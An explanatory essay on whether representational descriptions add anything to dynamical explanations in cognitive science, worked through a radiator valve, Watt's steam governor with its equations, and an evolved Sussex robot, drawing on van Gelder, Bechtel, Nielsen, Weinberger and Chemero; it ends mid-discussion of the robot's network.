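# Whether representational descriptions add predictive content to a full dynamical explanation

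## Dynamical explanations and representational descriptions

In cognitive science, a dynamical explanation uses equations to describe how a system's state changes over time and so account for its behaviour. A representational description treats some of the system's inner states as standing for things in the world. Researchers often offer both for the same animal or machine, and philosophers have argued since the 1990s over how the two relate. One question is what a representational description adds if the equations already predict everything the system will do.

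Even a device as simple as a thermostatic radiator valve can be described both dynamically and representationally. When the room warms up, a capsule of wax in the valve expands and pushes a pin, which narrows the valve and lets less hot water into the radiator. When the room cools, the wax shrinks and the valve opens again. One can describe this dynamically, with equations for the heat that enters and leaves the room and the wax, and calculate the temperature at any time. One can also describe it representationally, by saying that the position of the pin stands for the warmth of the room and that the valve opens or closes accordingly. The representational description is shorter and more familiar, but it is harder to say whether it contains anything that the dynamical one lacks.

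### States and how they change

A simplified version of the valve needs two equations:

dT/dt = −k(T − E) + h(S − c)

dc/dt = r(T + D − c)

T is the temperature of the room and c is the temperature of the wax. In the first equation, the room loses heat in proportion to the gap between T and the outdoor temperature E. It gains heat in proportion to the gap between c and S, the wax temperature at which the valve shuts. In the second, the wax temperature moves towards that of the air around it, which is T plus any extra warmth D that collects near the knob. The constants k, h and r set the rates of these changes.

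The *state* of the system at a given moment is the pair of numbers T and c, for instance 18 and 17 degrees. Its *state space* is the set of all such pairs, which forms a plane. Each state is a point on this plane, and each history of the room is a path. The two equations are the *law of change*, which fixes where the path goes next from any point. The remaining quantities are *parameters*. They affect how the state changes, but the law does not alter them. Turning the knob, for example, changes S.

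Suppose k = 1 and h = 4 per hour, with 5 degrees outdoors, S = 25 and D = 0. When the room and the wax are both at 21 degrees, the room loses heat at 16 degrees an hour and gains it at the same rate, so nothing changes. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature drops and then climbs back to 21. The state in which both are at 21 degrees is therefore an *attractor*, a state towards which nearby states move. The room and the wax are *coupled systems*, because each one's state appears in the other's equation.

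A change in a parameter can remove an attractor. People who wag their index fingers slowly can keep them steadily in phase or half a cycle apart. As they speed up, the second pattern breaks down and only the first remains stable. When they slow down, the second becomes possible again, but only at a speed somewhat below the one at which it broke down. Scott Kelso and his coworkers described all of this with a single equation for the relative phase of the fingers, which has speed as its parameter and no terms for muscles or nerves.

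### Standing for something

The representational description uses four terms. The *vehicle* is the physical state that does the representing, here the position of the pin. Its *content* is what it is supposed to stand for, such as that the room is at 21 degrees. The *producer* is the part that sets the vehicle, here the wax. The *consumer* is the part that uses the vehicle to guide what happens next, here the valve. The philosopher William Bechtel uses nearly the same scheme in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), with a thing represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user of that state.

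Suppose a curtain hangs over the knob and traps air that is 5 degrees warmer than the room. With D = 5, the equations give a new attractor, in which the wax sits at 22 degrees and the room at 17. In representational terms, this is *misrepresentation*. The pin is where it would be in a room at 22 degrees, the valve responds to that, and the people in the room are cold. In the equations, D has changed from 0 to 5 and the attractor has moved, but nothing counts as a mistake. Anyone who knew the equations and knew about the curtain could have predicted the 17 degrees without the idea of error.

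The pin moves up and down with the temperature, but if reliable covariation were enough for representation, the pin would represent the temperature behind the curtain and could never be wrong. Bechtel therefore considers how a consumer uses a state as well as what causes it. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he describes an instrument for detecting radiation leaks that has only ever given false alarms, because no leak has occurred. Its alarms still represent leaks, because their function, for the people who rely on them, is to signal leaks.

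His other example is a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that fire faster when small, blob-like shapes move across their field of view. The correlation alone fits "small moving blob" as well as it fits "bug". The frog's response to the firing favours "bug", because it is the response the frog needs to catch bugs.

Bechtel concedes that this notion is minimal and that, by its standard, representations are almost everywhere, in biochemical systems as well as in brains. People who want the word "representation" to mark something special about minds will want a stricter definition.

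### What a description can add

Describing a system as having representations might add a prediction or an explanation, or help people find out more about the system. An argument that it fails at one of these does not show that it fails at the others.

A piece of information adds a prediction if learning it should change what one expects. Wesley Salmon expressed a similar idea using probability: within a class of cases A, a feature C is relevant to an outcome B when P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of table salt that a witch has hexed by touching it with her wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so someone who learns that a sample is hexed salt can correctly predict that it will dissolve. But other table salt dissolves too, so the hex is irrelevant. The suspicion is that representational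 descriptions are irrelevant in a similar way, and that even if they are true and allow correct predictions, they add none for someone who already has the full dynamical explanation.

Explaining something means saying why it happens, which a successful prediction may not do. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a flagpole. One can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but neither is the reason the pole is that tall. Similarly, a falling barometer can be used to predict a storm but does not explain it.

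Helping researchers find out more is a separate contribution, because even a false idea can do it. Bechtel describes how biochemists studying fermentation supposed that it consists of a series of simpler reactions. This led them to look for intermediate substances that would be present in traces and would build up when an inhibitor blocked a particular enzyme. Bechtel calls such suppositions heuristics, because researchers proceed as if they were true and may discover that they are not. A representational description could help in the same way. A physiologist who suspects that certain cells stand for bugs has a reason to test what the frog does with a pellet the size of a bug. The description would still be useful for this even if the finished equations later made it unnecessary for prediction.

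### Two models of explanation

How much a complete set of equations explains depends on what an explanation is, and the parties to the dispute rely on two different models of explanation.

The older model, which philosophers call the covering-law model, treats an explanation as a kind of argument. According to Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), its premises are statements of particular fact C₁, …, Cₖ and general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ, and its conclusion E describes the thing to be explained. The laws must be needed to derive the conclusion. For example, one can explain the position of Mars on some night by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's earlier position and velocity. For Hempel, such an argument yields understanding because it shows that the event was to be expected.

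Dynamical equations fit Hempel's model of explanation without modification. The law of change is L, the starting state and the parameters are C, and the later state is E. On this model, deriving all of a system's behaviour from such laws also explains it, which leaves nothing for a representational description to explain.

Could a representational description explain without predicting? Hempel thought that every adequate explanation of an event could have served as a prediction if someone had known the premises early enough. Michael Scriven objected with the case of paresis, a disease whose only cause is syphilis. A patient's syphilis seems to explain the paresis, yet few people with syphilis develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted that this patient would. Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains winning the sweepstake.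 He did not defend the converse claim, that every adequate prediction is also an explanation. For example, measurements may give excellent grounds for expecting a metal's resistance to rise with its temperature without showing why it does.

The flagpole is a counterexample to Hempel's model. Calculating its height from its shadow with the laws of optics satisfies all of his conditions but explains nothing about the height. Many philosophers concluded that an explanation has to cite causes, and many of them also required a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth radiates infrared, and certain gases absorb the infrared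 and so hold in the heat. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), claim only that in many cases in the life sciences, looking for an explanation means looking for the right mechanism.

Hempel uses the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure to explain why the oxygen in a particular cylinder expanded. The Open Encyclopedia's entry objects that a gas law describes what gases generally do without explaining why they do it.

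Bechtel applies this distinction to dynamical models. In James Townsend and Jerome Busemeyer's model of decision making, the equations link quantities such as the value a person attaches to a consequence and the strength of a preference. These quantities are features of the behaviour and need not correspond to any part of the brain. Like a law, the model lets us work out what would happen if the values were different, and Bechtel counts it as a covering-law explanation. It leaves open what goes on inside the person to make the law hold. Bechtel thinks the two kinds of explanation complement each other, but other philosophers see mechanistic and dynamical explanation as rivals.

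Wanting a mechanistic explanation does not by itself commit anyone to representations. One can list the wax, the pin and the valve, and describe what each does to the next, without mentioning what the pin stands for. Bechtel finds it unsurprising that representations appear in mechanistic accounts, because such an account has to show how information gets through the system to the parts that use it.

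### Why researchers assumed representations, and why some came to doubt them

Early cognitive science was interested in inner stand-ins because they offered an obvious way to explain how an animal fits its behaviour to things outside it: some of its inner states carry information about those things. In a 1980 definition that Bechtel quotes, Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that a symbol X designates a thing Y for some process P if P's behaviour, once it receives X, depends on Y. For that process, having the symbol is then as good as having the thing. The idea is most persuasive for long-range planning, where the things in question are not there to respond to. By the early 1990s, Michael Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, could call it the received opinion that cognition is the manipulation of representations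 by computational mechanisms.

Some of the doubt came from robotics. At MIT, Rodney Brooks built mobile robots from layers of simple controllers, each linking sensors to motors fairly directly. The robots found their way around cluttered rooms without a central model of their surroundings. Traditional AI researchers had expected any such machine to need an objective model of the world, with every object identified and tracked. Brooks was arguing against this kind of detailed model. A later history that shares its main title with his best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics took him to advocate no representation at all.

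The dynamical work of the same decade went further. Wheeler argued that cognition is the evolution of a state through a state space, in systems that do not compute. Tim van Gelder and Robert Port presented the dynamical approach as a new worldview for cognitive science, and van Gelder took the steam engine's governor as his model of a device that regulates itself without representing anything. Van Gelder and Port allowed that states, attractors and trajectories might have a representational role, but they held that the law of change applies to numbers, not to these things as representations. Many dynamicists, however, reject the classical view that cognition requires inner states that bear information, as Anthony Chemero pointed out in *Dynamical explanation and mental representations* (2001). His earlier paper, *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance* (2000), separated the claim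 that such states do not exist from a claim about how best to understand the systems. He thought only the second claim might prove true.

### What to check in a given case

A reader who has to judge a particular case can take the checks in this order:

1. Write out both descriptions of the same system in full. The steam governor is the usual practice piece.
2. State the argument that the representational description is idle, with its premises, and note whether its conclusion concerns prediction only.
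3. Ask whether the dynamical account really is complete, and whether it explains the behaviour as well as predicting it.
4. Settle what counts as a representation, which content the state has, and what that content is meant to explain.
5. Compare the predictions that people can make from each description when they lack the full equations, or the computing power to run them.
6. Find out which description has led anyone to a new experiment.
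7. Try both on systems less simple than a governor, such as simulated agents that evolved to do a task, or the motor cortex, the brain area that drives movement.
8. For a trained neural network, whose equations are available from the start, set the supposed representation from outside and see whether the output changes as its content implies. Then look at what claims of this kind have correctly predicted.

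## Describing one machine in both ways: the steam governor

The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines keeps them running at a nearly steady speed. It is simple enough to understand completely, so it is a good machine for comparing the two kinds of description. Van Gelder's 1995 article *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* made it the standard example.

In the eighteenth century, cotton manufacturers wanted steam engines to replace horses and water power. A piston only moves back and forth, so engineers used it to turn a heavy flywheel, which could then drive spinning and weaving machines. *What else could it be?* (2010), a summary of van Gelder's article, describes how the flywheel's speed varied with the steam pressure and the engine's workload, while the machines needed a constant speed. A worker could keep adjusting the throttle valve, which controls the flow of steam,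 but would be slow to react.

Watt's solution came from windmills. The flywheel turns an upright rod, the spindle. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and when it slows, they sink. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so that the valve closes as the arms rise and opens as they fall. The engine therefore gets less steam when it runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly.

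### The equation for the arms

Let θ be the angle between each arm and the vertical, and let ω be the speed of the engine in radians per second (a full turn is about 6.28 radians). θ' is the rate at which the angle changes, and θ'' is the rate at which θ' changes. Then

θ'' = (nω)² cosθ sinθ − (g/l) sinθ − rθ'

Here n is the number of turns the spindle makes for each turn of the engine, l is the length of an arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures the friction in the hinges.

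The first term is the outward effect of the spinning. It contains sinθ because a ball further from the spindle moves in a wider circle, which makes the outward force stronger. It contains cosθ because that force is horizontal, and only its component along the ball's arc can raise the arm. The second term is the effect of gravity, which pulls the arm down. The third is friction, which opposes the arm's movement and lets it settle at a steady angle instead of swinging forever.

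Suppose n = 1, l = 0.3 m and g = 9.81 m/s², so that g/l is 32.7. Suppose also that someone has disconnected the throttle and can set the engine's speed at will. The arms stay still when the first two terms cancel, which happens when cosθ = 32.7/ω². This gives an angle of about 48° at 7 rad/s and about 59° at 8 rad/s. Below about 5.7 rad/s, 32.7/ω² is greater than 1, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. Gravity then pulls the arms down from every angle until they hang straight.

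Now suppose the speed jumps from 7 to 8 rad/s. At that instant the arms are still at 48°, so calculating the speed from the angle alone would give 7. But the arms have begun to accelerate, because the outward term has risen from 24.4 to 31.8 while gravity's has stayed at 24.4, which makes θ'' about 7.5 rad/s². The arms rise, and with little friction they overshoot. With no friction they would reach about 69°, the angle for a steady 9.6 rad/s, before falling back. The angle alone can therefore give a speed that is too low or too high while the engine turns at a constant 8 rad/s.

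### Closing the loop

With the throttle connected again, the engine's speed depends on the arms as well as the other way round. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the equation for the engine as

Iω' = P₁ − P

P₁ is the torque, or turning force, that the steam provides. P is the opposing torque from the engine's workload, and I is the rotational inertia, which measures how hard it is to change the speed. P₁ depends on the throttle, and therefore on the arm angle θ. The angle thus affects the speed, which was treated as given in the equation for the arms, so the governor and the engine are coupled.

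Suppose the steam provides a torque of 300 cosθ units and the engine drives four looms, each with a load of 50. The speed is steady when P₁ = P, that is, when 300 cosθ = 200. The arms then stand at 48° and the engine runs at 7.0 rad/s. If someone connects a fifth loom, the load exceeds the torque and the engine slows, so the arms sink and the valve opens. With enough friction to damp the swings, the system settles again when 300 cosθ = 250, with the arms at 34° and the engine at 6.3 rad/s. According to the same equation, an engine with a fixed throttle would slow down until it stopped.

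The engine does not return to 7.0. Weinberger points out that the governor could not work if it kept speed constant, as people usually say it does. The arms both respond to the speed and set the valve, so the valve cannot let in a different amount of steam unless the speed is different. The engineer William Siemens similarly observed in *On Uniform Rotation* (1866) that Watt's governor cannot open the valve further without a drop in the engine's speed. In Weinberger's textbook version of the equations, the settled speed falls with the square root of a quantity that rises with the load, so the drop is usually modest.

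Controllers that bring a machine back to exactly the same speed did not appear until the 1920s. A car's cruise control is one example. It adds up past differences between the actual speed and the desired speed, and sets the engine's power using both this total and the current difference. On a hill, the total grows until the engine has the extra power it needs, then stays at that level after the difference has disappeared. Weinberger argues that such a device must keep track of the desired speed internally, whereas nothing inside Watt's governor corresponds to a desired speed.

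### The computational governor that van Gelder imagined

Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary one that solves the problem by computation. This machine repeatedly measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change and then how far to turn the valve, and turns it.

Wheeler, who discusses a 1992 version of the argument, lists the parts such a machine would need, including meters for speed and steam pressure, devices for the two calculations, something to turn the valve, and an executive to put the steps in the right order. The parts pass representations to one another. For example, the speed meter sends a representation of the speed to the device that calculates the discrepancy.

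Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. The valve moves while the arms move, and the arms move while the engine's speed changes. *What else could it be?* says that the computation could in principle take ten years, provided that this was quick enough to keep the flywheel at a constant speed. The motion of the arms, by contrast, depends on the engine's speed at that moment. The same post concludes that Watt's device has no problem with time lags, but this is true only of the delay between measuring and adjusting. In the example above, the arms still need roughly half a second to swing from 48° to the top of their frictionless arc.

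Wheeler argues that even a simpler computational governor than van Gelder's would have to contain representations and parts that exchange them, or it would not be a computational governor. Wheeler is responding to a possible objection that van Gelder made the computational version needlessly elaborate, so that anything would look unlike it. Wheeler thinks people who believe in representations have to find some in the device that Watt actually built.

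That demand is fair, but meeting it doesn't require showing that the governor computes. A machine could perform none of the calculations on van Gelder's list and still have one state that stands for something. The obvious candidate is the angle of the arms, which would be the vehicle. The engine's speed would be the content, the spindle and arms the producer, and the valve the consumer.

### Van Gelder's reasons and Bechtel's replies

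Van Gelder and Bechtel roughly agree on what a representation is. Van Gelder defines it as a state that stands in for another state of affairs under a general scheme, and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards that state of affairs. The angle arguably has such a scheme, because in a governor at rest each angle between 0° and 90° corresponds to exactly one speed. Van Gelder nevertheless gave four reasons for denying that the angle represents the speed.

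Van Gelder argues that calling the governor's arm angle a representation explains nothing, and he observes that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel answers that this proves little, because those explanations rely on the idea without using the word. Van Gelder himself says that the arms rise as the wheel speeds up and that this closes the valve. A flywheel's speed cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to encode the speed in a form that the linkage could use. Bechtel says that to help someone who did not understand the machine, we would start by pointing out how the angle registers the speed.

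A follower of van Gelder could accept all of that and still ask what "represents" adds to "causes". The speed raises the arms and the arms close the valve, which is enough to explain why the valve closes. Bechtel's strongest point explains why the arms are there at all. Watt needed something that changed with the speed and could also push on a valve. But this gives no new prediction about how the finished machine will behave. *What else could it be?* goes too far the other way in claiming that one can describe the whole device without referring to the angle of the arms. The post's own description has the valve opening and closing according to the height of the arms.

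Van Gelder's next reason is that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make one a representation of the other. *What else could it be?* gives the example of ice cream consumption, which correlates with accidental deaths but does not represent them. Bechtel agrees, and this is why his account requires a user. The bearings of a steam engine presumably get warmer as it runs faster, but no part of the engine uses that warmth, whereas Watt designed the governor so that the valve would use the angle.

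The user is harder to identify in some machines. Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) describes a simpler regulator, found in some clockwork, in which a pendulum ball swings round inside a circular case. When the clockwork speeds up, the ball presses against the case, and the friction slows the clockwork down. The pressure varies with speed and helps to control it, much as the angle does in Watt's governor. But the ball itself acts as the brake, and there is no separate valve for it to guide. Anyone applying Bechtel's scheme would have to decide whether the case counts as a user of the pressure, or whether this machine regulates its speed without a representation.

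Van Gelder also denied that the arm angle and the engine speed are properly correlated. Except at equilibrium, the angle lags behind the speed, even as the arms adjust the valve. Wheeler stresses that these periods are the important ones, because that is when the governor has to correct the engine's speed. A correlation that breaks down during those periods can hardly explain how the governor keeps the speed steady.

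Bechtel has two answers to this. First, effects often follow their causes only after several steps, so anyone who thinks an effect can represent its cause already expects some delay. Second, an account based on use allows for misrepresentation, so Bechtel can say that in the example of the jump, the angle for an instant represents the speed as 7 rad/s when it is 8.

This makes the lag compatible with representation, but it also means that the angle is somewhat wrong during most of the governor's useful work. The lag is also useful. According to *What else could it be?*, it helps the valve adjust smoothly when the speed changes abruptly. In 2010, the philosopher Nielsen noted that substantial misrepresentation leaves room for substantial improvement, whereas people generally considered Watt's governor an optimal solution. Engineers did eventually improve on it, but cruise control corrects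 the change in the settled speed, and the angle of a settled governor already matches the speed. Nielsen's remark therefore still counts against the idea that the angle alone represents the speed.

Van Gelder's remaining reason, which he considered the deepest, is that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. He thought representation was "the wrong sort of conceptual tool" for such a relationship. In the version Wheeler reports, the argument is against the idea that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. That idea requires a one-way relation, but the angle is both an effect of the speed and, through the throttle, a cause of it.

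Bechtel sees no reason why a representation could not affect the thing it represents. A speedometer does this when the driver sees the needle at 80 and eases off the accelerator, which slows the car and makes the needle drop. The needle and the speed affect each other through the driver, and the needle still shows the speed. A defender of van Gelder might object that a speedometer represents only because the driver understands it, but that is a separate objection, since it would apply equally to a gauge that had no influence on the car.

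Bechtel also rejects the suggestion that the governor is too tightly coupled to break down into parts. He separates it into three components that work on different principles. Steam pressure and the load's resistance determine the flywheel's speed, centrifugal force determines the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage determines how far the valve opens. The components constantly influence one another, but one can still say what each contributes.

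These replies show that the angle can be a stand-in for engine speed in Bechtel's modest sense. The lag is still awkward for this description, because the angle often misrepresents the speed even when the equation is accurate.

### Nielsen's step: solving the equation for the speed

Nielsen's remedy was to look at more than the angle. The equation for the arms gives their acceleration when one knows the speed, but one can rearrange it to give the speed instead:

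ω = (1/n) √[(θ'' + rθ' + (g/l) sinθ) / (sinθ cosθ)]

The angle, its rate of change and its acceleration determine the speed, whether or not the arms have settled. We can check this just after the jump, when the arms are at 48°, θ' is 0 and θ'' is about 7.5. The numerator is then 7.5 + 24.4, or about 31.8 using the unrounded terms, and the denominator is 0.497. Dividing gives 64, and its square root is 8, the correct speed.

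The formula also works at the top of the frictionless swing, where the arms are at 69°, momentarily still, and accelerating downwards at about 9.4 rad/s². The angle alone would suggest a speed of 9.6, but the formula again gives 8. The angle still lags behind the speed, but the lag no longer produces an error. The angle is part of an accurate representation of the speed, and it seemed late and inaccurate only because it was taken alone.

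The formula fails in one situation, when the arms hang straight down and stay there, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then both zero. The arms would be in the same state whether the engine was turning at 2 rad/s or at 5.

Nielsen offered this as part of an answer to Chemero, who had challenged believers in representation to explain what it adds once we have a formal account of the system. Nielsen starts from the premise that a representational account could add explanatory value only if it were as detailed as the dynamical one. An account that mentions only the angle is less detailed, but one that includes all three quantities covers the arms while they are moving as well as after they settle.

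Nielsen also thought that people should pay more attention to the consumer when they decide what varies with what. A correlation is not enough to establish a representation that the system can use, even if information about the thing represented would be useful to it. Nielsen concluded that, if the detailed account is right, it is hard to see the dynamical and representational accounts as rivals, and it would be better to speak of a dynamical account of the representational structure.

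The algebra produces no new prediction. The 7.5 came from putting a speed of 8 into the equation, so solving the equation for speed gives 8 again. Someone who has filmed the arms but cannot see the engine could use the formula to work out how fast the engine was turning. That would be useful, but the dynamical equation makes it possible, and the person need not think of the arms as representing anything.

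The algebra does not single out speed as the thing represented, because someone who knew the speed could solve the same equation for gravity. On the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s², the arms of this governor would settle at 84° instead of 48° when the spindle turned at 7 rad/s, and an observer could calculate the Moon's gravity from that angle. Few people would conclude that the arms represent gravity. If they represent speed and not gravity, this must be because of what the rest of the machine does with them, as Bechtel and Nielsen both say, and the rearranged equation does not describe the rest of the machine.

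How the rest of the machine uses them causes a problem for Nielsen. In the equations above, the steam torque depends only on the angle. When the arms are at 48°, the valve lets in the same amount of steam whether the engine has been running steadily at 7 rad/s or has just jumped to 8. The arms accelerate differently in the two cases, but at that moment the difference does not affect the valve. So the angle sets the valve even though it sometimes misrepresents the speed, and the valve does not use the combination that always represents the speed correctly.

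One could reply on Nielsen's behalf that the linkage moves with the arms, so if the arms are accelerating, the valve is too, and this affects how much steam reaches the engine over the next half second. That is true, but then the consumer's "use" of the acceleration is just the later course of the motion, which the equations already describe. A clearer case would be a governor with an extra part, which Watt's lacks, that closed the valve further when the arms were rising quickly. The rate of change would then have its own effect on the valve.

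Nielsen therefore shows that a representational account can describe the relation between the arms and the speed as accurately as the dynamical one. But the accuracy comes from the dynamical equation, as Nielsen more or less accepts by using the phrase "a dynamical account of the representational structure". Whether the structure counts as representational depends on the consumer, and the evidence on that point favours treating only the angle as a representation.

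### Speed or workload?

Weinberger criticises both van Gelder and Nielsen for concentrating on the equation for the arms. That equation is nearly the same as the one for a pendulum on a rotating hinge, and it includes neither the steam nor the workload. In the complete system at equilibrium, the workload determines how much steam the engine needs, which determines the angle and the speed. Weinberger therefore thinks it is misleading to see the governor only as a device for holding the speed within a narrow range, when it also matches the supply of steam to the demand.

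This gives the angle a second possible content. In the example with the looms, a settled angle of 48° corresponds to both a speed of 7.0 rad/s and a load of 200 units. If a representation stands for whatever its consumer needs to respond to, and the valve's job is to supply enough steam for the load, then the angle might represent the load.

When someone connects the fifth loom, the load rises to 250, but for an instant the engine is still running at 7.0 rad/s and the arms are still at 48°. At that instant, the angle is correct if it represents the speed but mistaken if it represents the load. The engine then slows down because the valve is letting in too little steam. Both equations are the same on either reading, and so is the prediction that the engine will settle at 6.3 rad/s.

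## Stating the argument that representational descriptions are idle

Van Gelder denied that the governor's arm angle represents the engine's speed. Chemero grants that it does, but thinks that saying so adds nothing for someone who already has the equations. He made the argument in 2000 and restated it in his 2009 book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*, using a robot with an evolved control network as his main example.

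### A definition that the other side accepts

Anyone who argues against representations needs a definition of them that defenders accept, since otherwise the defenders can reply that they meant something else. *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), a blog post that summarises part of the book, describes his search for a minimal definition that would bother few people without being too easy a target. He settled on one derived from Millikan. A feature R₀ of a system is a representation for that system if and only if it meets three conditions:

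- (R1) R₀ stands between a producer and a consumer that are standardised to fit each other.
- (R2) The function of R₀ is to adapt the consumer to some aspect A₀ of the environment, by getting the system to behave in a way that suits A₀. R₀ has this function even when A₀ is not the case.
- (R3) There are other states R₁, …, Rₙ, which are transformations of R₀, and their function is to adapt the consumer to corresponding transformations of A₀.

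The radiator valve passes all three tests. Its manufacturer designed the wax and the valve to work together. The function of the pin's position at 21 degrees is to make the valve respond in a way that suits a room at that temperature, and the position keeps this function even when a curtain over the knob makes it wrong for the room. Other positions do the same for other temperatures.

Millikan holds that a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and animals still have hearts for that reason. Two physically identical objects could therefore have different functions, which matters for the proof below.

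Some philosophers require more than these three conditions. Brian Cantwell Smith holds that a frog following a fly with its eyes is merely tracking it, and represents the fly only if it can keep tracking the fly once it is out of sight. For Rick Grush, a representation is an inner model that predicts the next state of something, such as an arm, from its present state, so that the animal need not wait for slow feedback from the arm. Chemero thought that Smith's condition would exclude many states that psychologists call representations. He set Grush's account aside because it was designed for parts of the agent's own body and did not explain how a state comes to be about the environment.

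### Two hypotheses and a stance

Chemero separates two claims that opponents of representation had often made together. The *nature hypothesis* is that cognitive systems contain no representations, and the *knowledge hypothesis* is that our best explanations of cognitive systems do not need to mention representations.

He rejects the nature hypothesis. Under the definition above, even the governor contains a representation. The robots that encouraged doubts about representation raise a similar problem. In *For Whom the Bell Tolls?*, Wheeler describes a robot by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues that continually maps the obstacles around it relative to its heading. The robot does not store the map. Wheeler wanted to challenge the orthodox view of cognition, but he accepted that the map was a kind of representation.

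Someone who accepts the knowledge hypothesis can agree that the map or the arm angle is a representation and still leave that fact out of the explanation. Chemero calls this approach the *dynamical stance*, after the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. Someone taking the intentional stance towards a chess program assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules, and predicts its moves from those assumptions without looking at the code. In the dynamical stance, one works from the equations without asking whether any of the states represent something.

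A stance is worth taking only if it produces results, so Chemero sets two requirements. There must be a large class of dynamical models that need no representational "gloss", and these must include the best explanations of cognitive phenomena. Only research can settle whether the second requirement is met. He supports the first with examples, the most detailed of which is a robot from the University of Sussex.

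### The robot that found a white target

*Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes the robot, a cylinder about 15 cm across that hangs from a moving frame in a dark arena. The robot has a camera, and a small network of artificial neurons controls its movements.

The team evolved the network rather than designing it. They started with 30 copies of a randomly generated network that did something "vaguely interesting", scored them by how close they brought the robot to a white target, and bred the next generation mainly from the better ones, with random mutations. The first target was a strip of white paper 150 cm wide. When the networks could find it, the team replaced it with one 22 cm wide. Within six generations they had a network that could handle random starting positions and targets that were smaller, differently shaped or in new places. It could also follow a white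 cylinder that the experimenters pushed around the arena, which none of its ancestors had been required to do.

Each unit in the network adds up the signals it receives, plus random noise of at most 0.1 in either direction. If the total x is between 0 and 2, the unit's output is x/2. The output is 0 if x is below that range and 1 if x is above it. When a unit's incoming signals add up to more than 0.75, it also switches off the output of any unit to which it has an inhibitory connection.

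With such simple rules, one can work out why a network behaves as it does. For instance, a robot has to move before it has seen anything, or it might never find the target. *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1993) reports that nearly all the successful networks contained a unit with at least three excitatory feedback loops. Suppose noise gives a unit with three loops an output of 0.05. The loops return 0.15, which the unit halves to 0.075, so its output grows by half at each step and reaches its maximum of 1 in eight steps, even without further noise. The loops then return 3, more than the 2 needed to keep the output at 1, and the unit stays on until another unit vetoes it. With a single loop, the output would halve at each step.

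In the robot that found the white target, only two patches of the camera image affect movement. If patch 1 is bright, the robot goes straight ahead, whatever is in patch 2. If patch 1 is dark, the robot turns on the spot when patch 2 is either dark or very bright, and moves in a circle of medium radius when patch 2 is fairly bright. So the robot turns until the target is in patch 1 and then heads for it. If it loses the target, it starts turning again. The circling helped the robot follow the cylinder smoothly.

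### A map of where the robot will end up

Chemero presents the robot and its surroundings as two coupled systems. One is the network, and the other can be described with only two numbers: how far the robot is from the middle of the space, and how far clockwise it would have to turn to face the middle. One can then draw a *phase portrait*, a picture of the state space with arrows showing where the state goes from each point. In Chemero's example, the portrait has one attractor, at the target, so one can predict that the robot will succeed on every trial.

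This account does not quite match what the Sussex team published. Harvey and colleagues give no phase portrait for the robot that found the white target. They refer to Husbands, Harvey and Cliff's *Circle in the round* for the method, and that paper is also Chemero's source for the portrait. *General visual robot controller networks via artificial evolution* (Cliff, Harvey and Husbands 1993) applies the method to a different robot, C2, which exists only in simulation. C2's task is to reach the centre of a round arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling, so the distance to the centre is a natural coordinate.

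To draw the portrait for C2, Cliff and colleagues calculated how much light each of its two eyes would receive at every distance and angle, for walls of a given height. They then divided the state space into regions where each eye receives a constant amount of light. For each region, they worked out how the network's main feedback loops would settle with that input, and drew arrows showing which way the robot would therefore most probably move. The robot's actual paths, plotted in the same space, agreed well with the arrows.

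For walls 5 units high, the portrait has two attractors, one of them dominant. Predicting that the robot always succeeds therefore requires either that it does well at both attractors or that every starting point leads to the good one. Cliff and colleagues say that, at any wall height, there is at least one attractor where the robot behaves almost optimally. The arrows also show only the most likely moves, and noise can make the robot do something else. The portrait therefore does not quite support the prediction that the robot will succeed on every trial.

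This does little to weaken Chemero's argument, which requires only that someone can predict the robot's behaviour from its dynamics without mentioning representations. Cliff and colleagues did that for C2, and one can do it for the robot with the white target by using the rules given above. The team also shared Chemero's attitude. In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (1992), Cliff, Husbands and Harvey say they regard their networks as dynamical systems rather than devices for transforming representations. They find this view less encumbering and less likely to encourage misleading talk about what a network intends.

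### The same nodes as representations

Chemero then describes the robot's network in representational terms. The visual input nodes are the producers. They cause patterns of activation in intermediate nodes, and these patterns represent the position of the target. Three further nodes, which drive the motors, are the consumers.

This description meets the definition. The producers and consumers fit each other because they evolved together. The patterns have the function of getting the robot to the target, because networks whose patterns got it there had more descendants. Different patterns suit different positions of the target. The description also allows for error. Some of the other networks that Harvey and colleagues tested chased spots of reflected light on the walls, and one could say they misrepresented the spots as targets.

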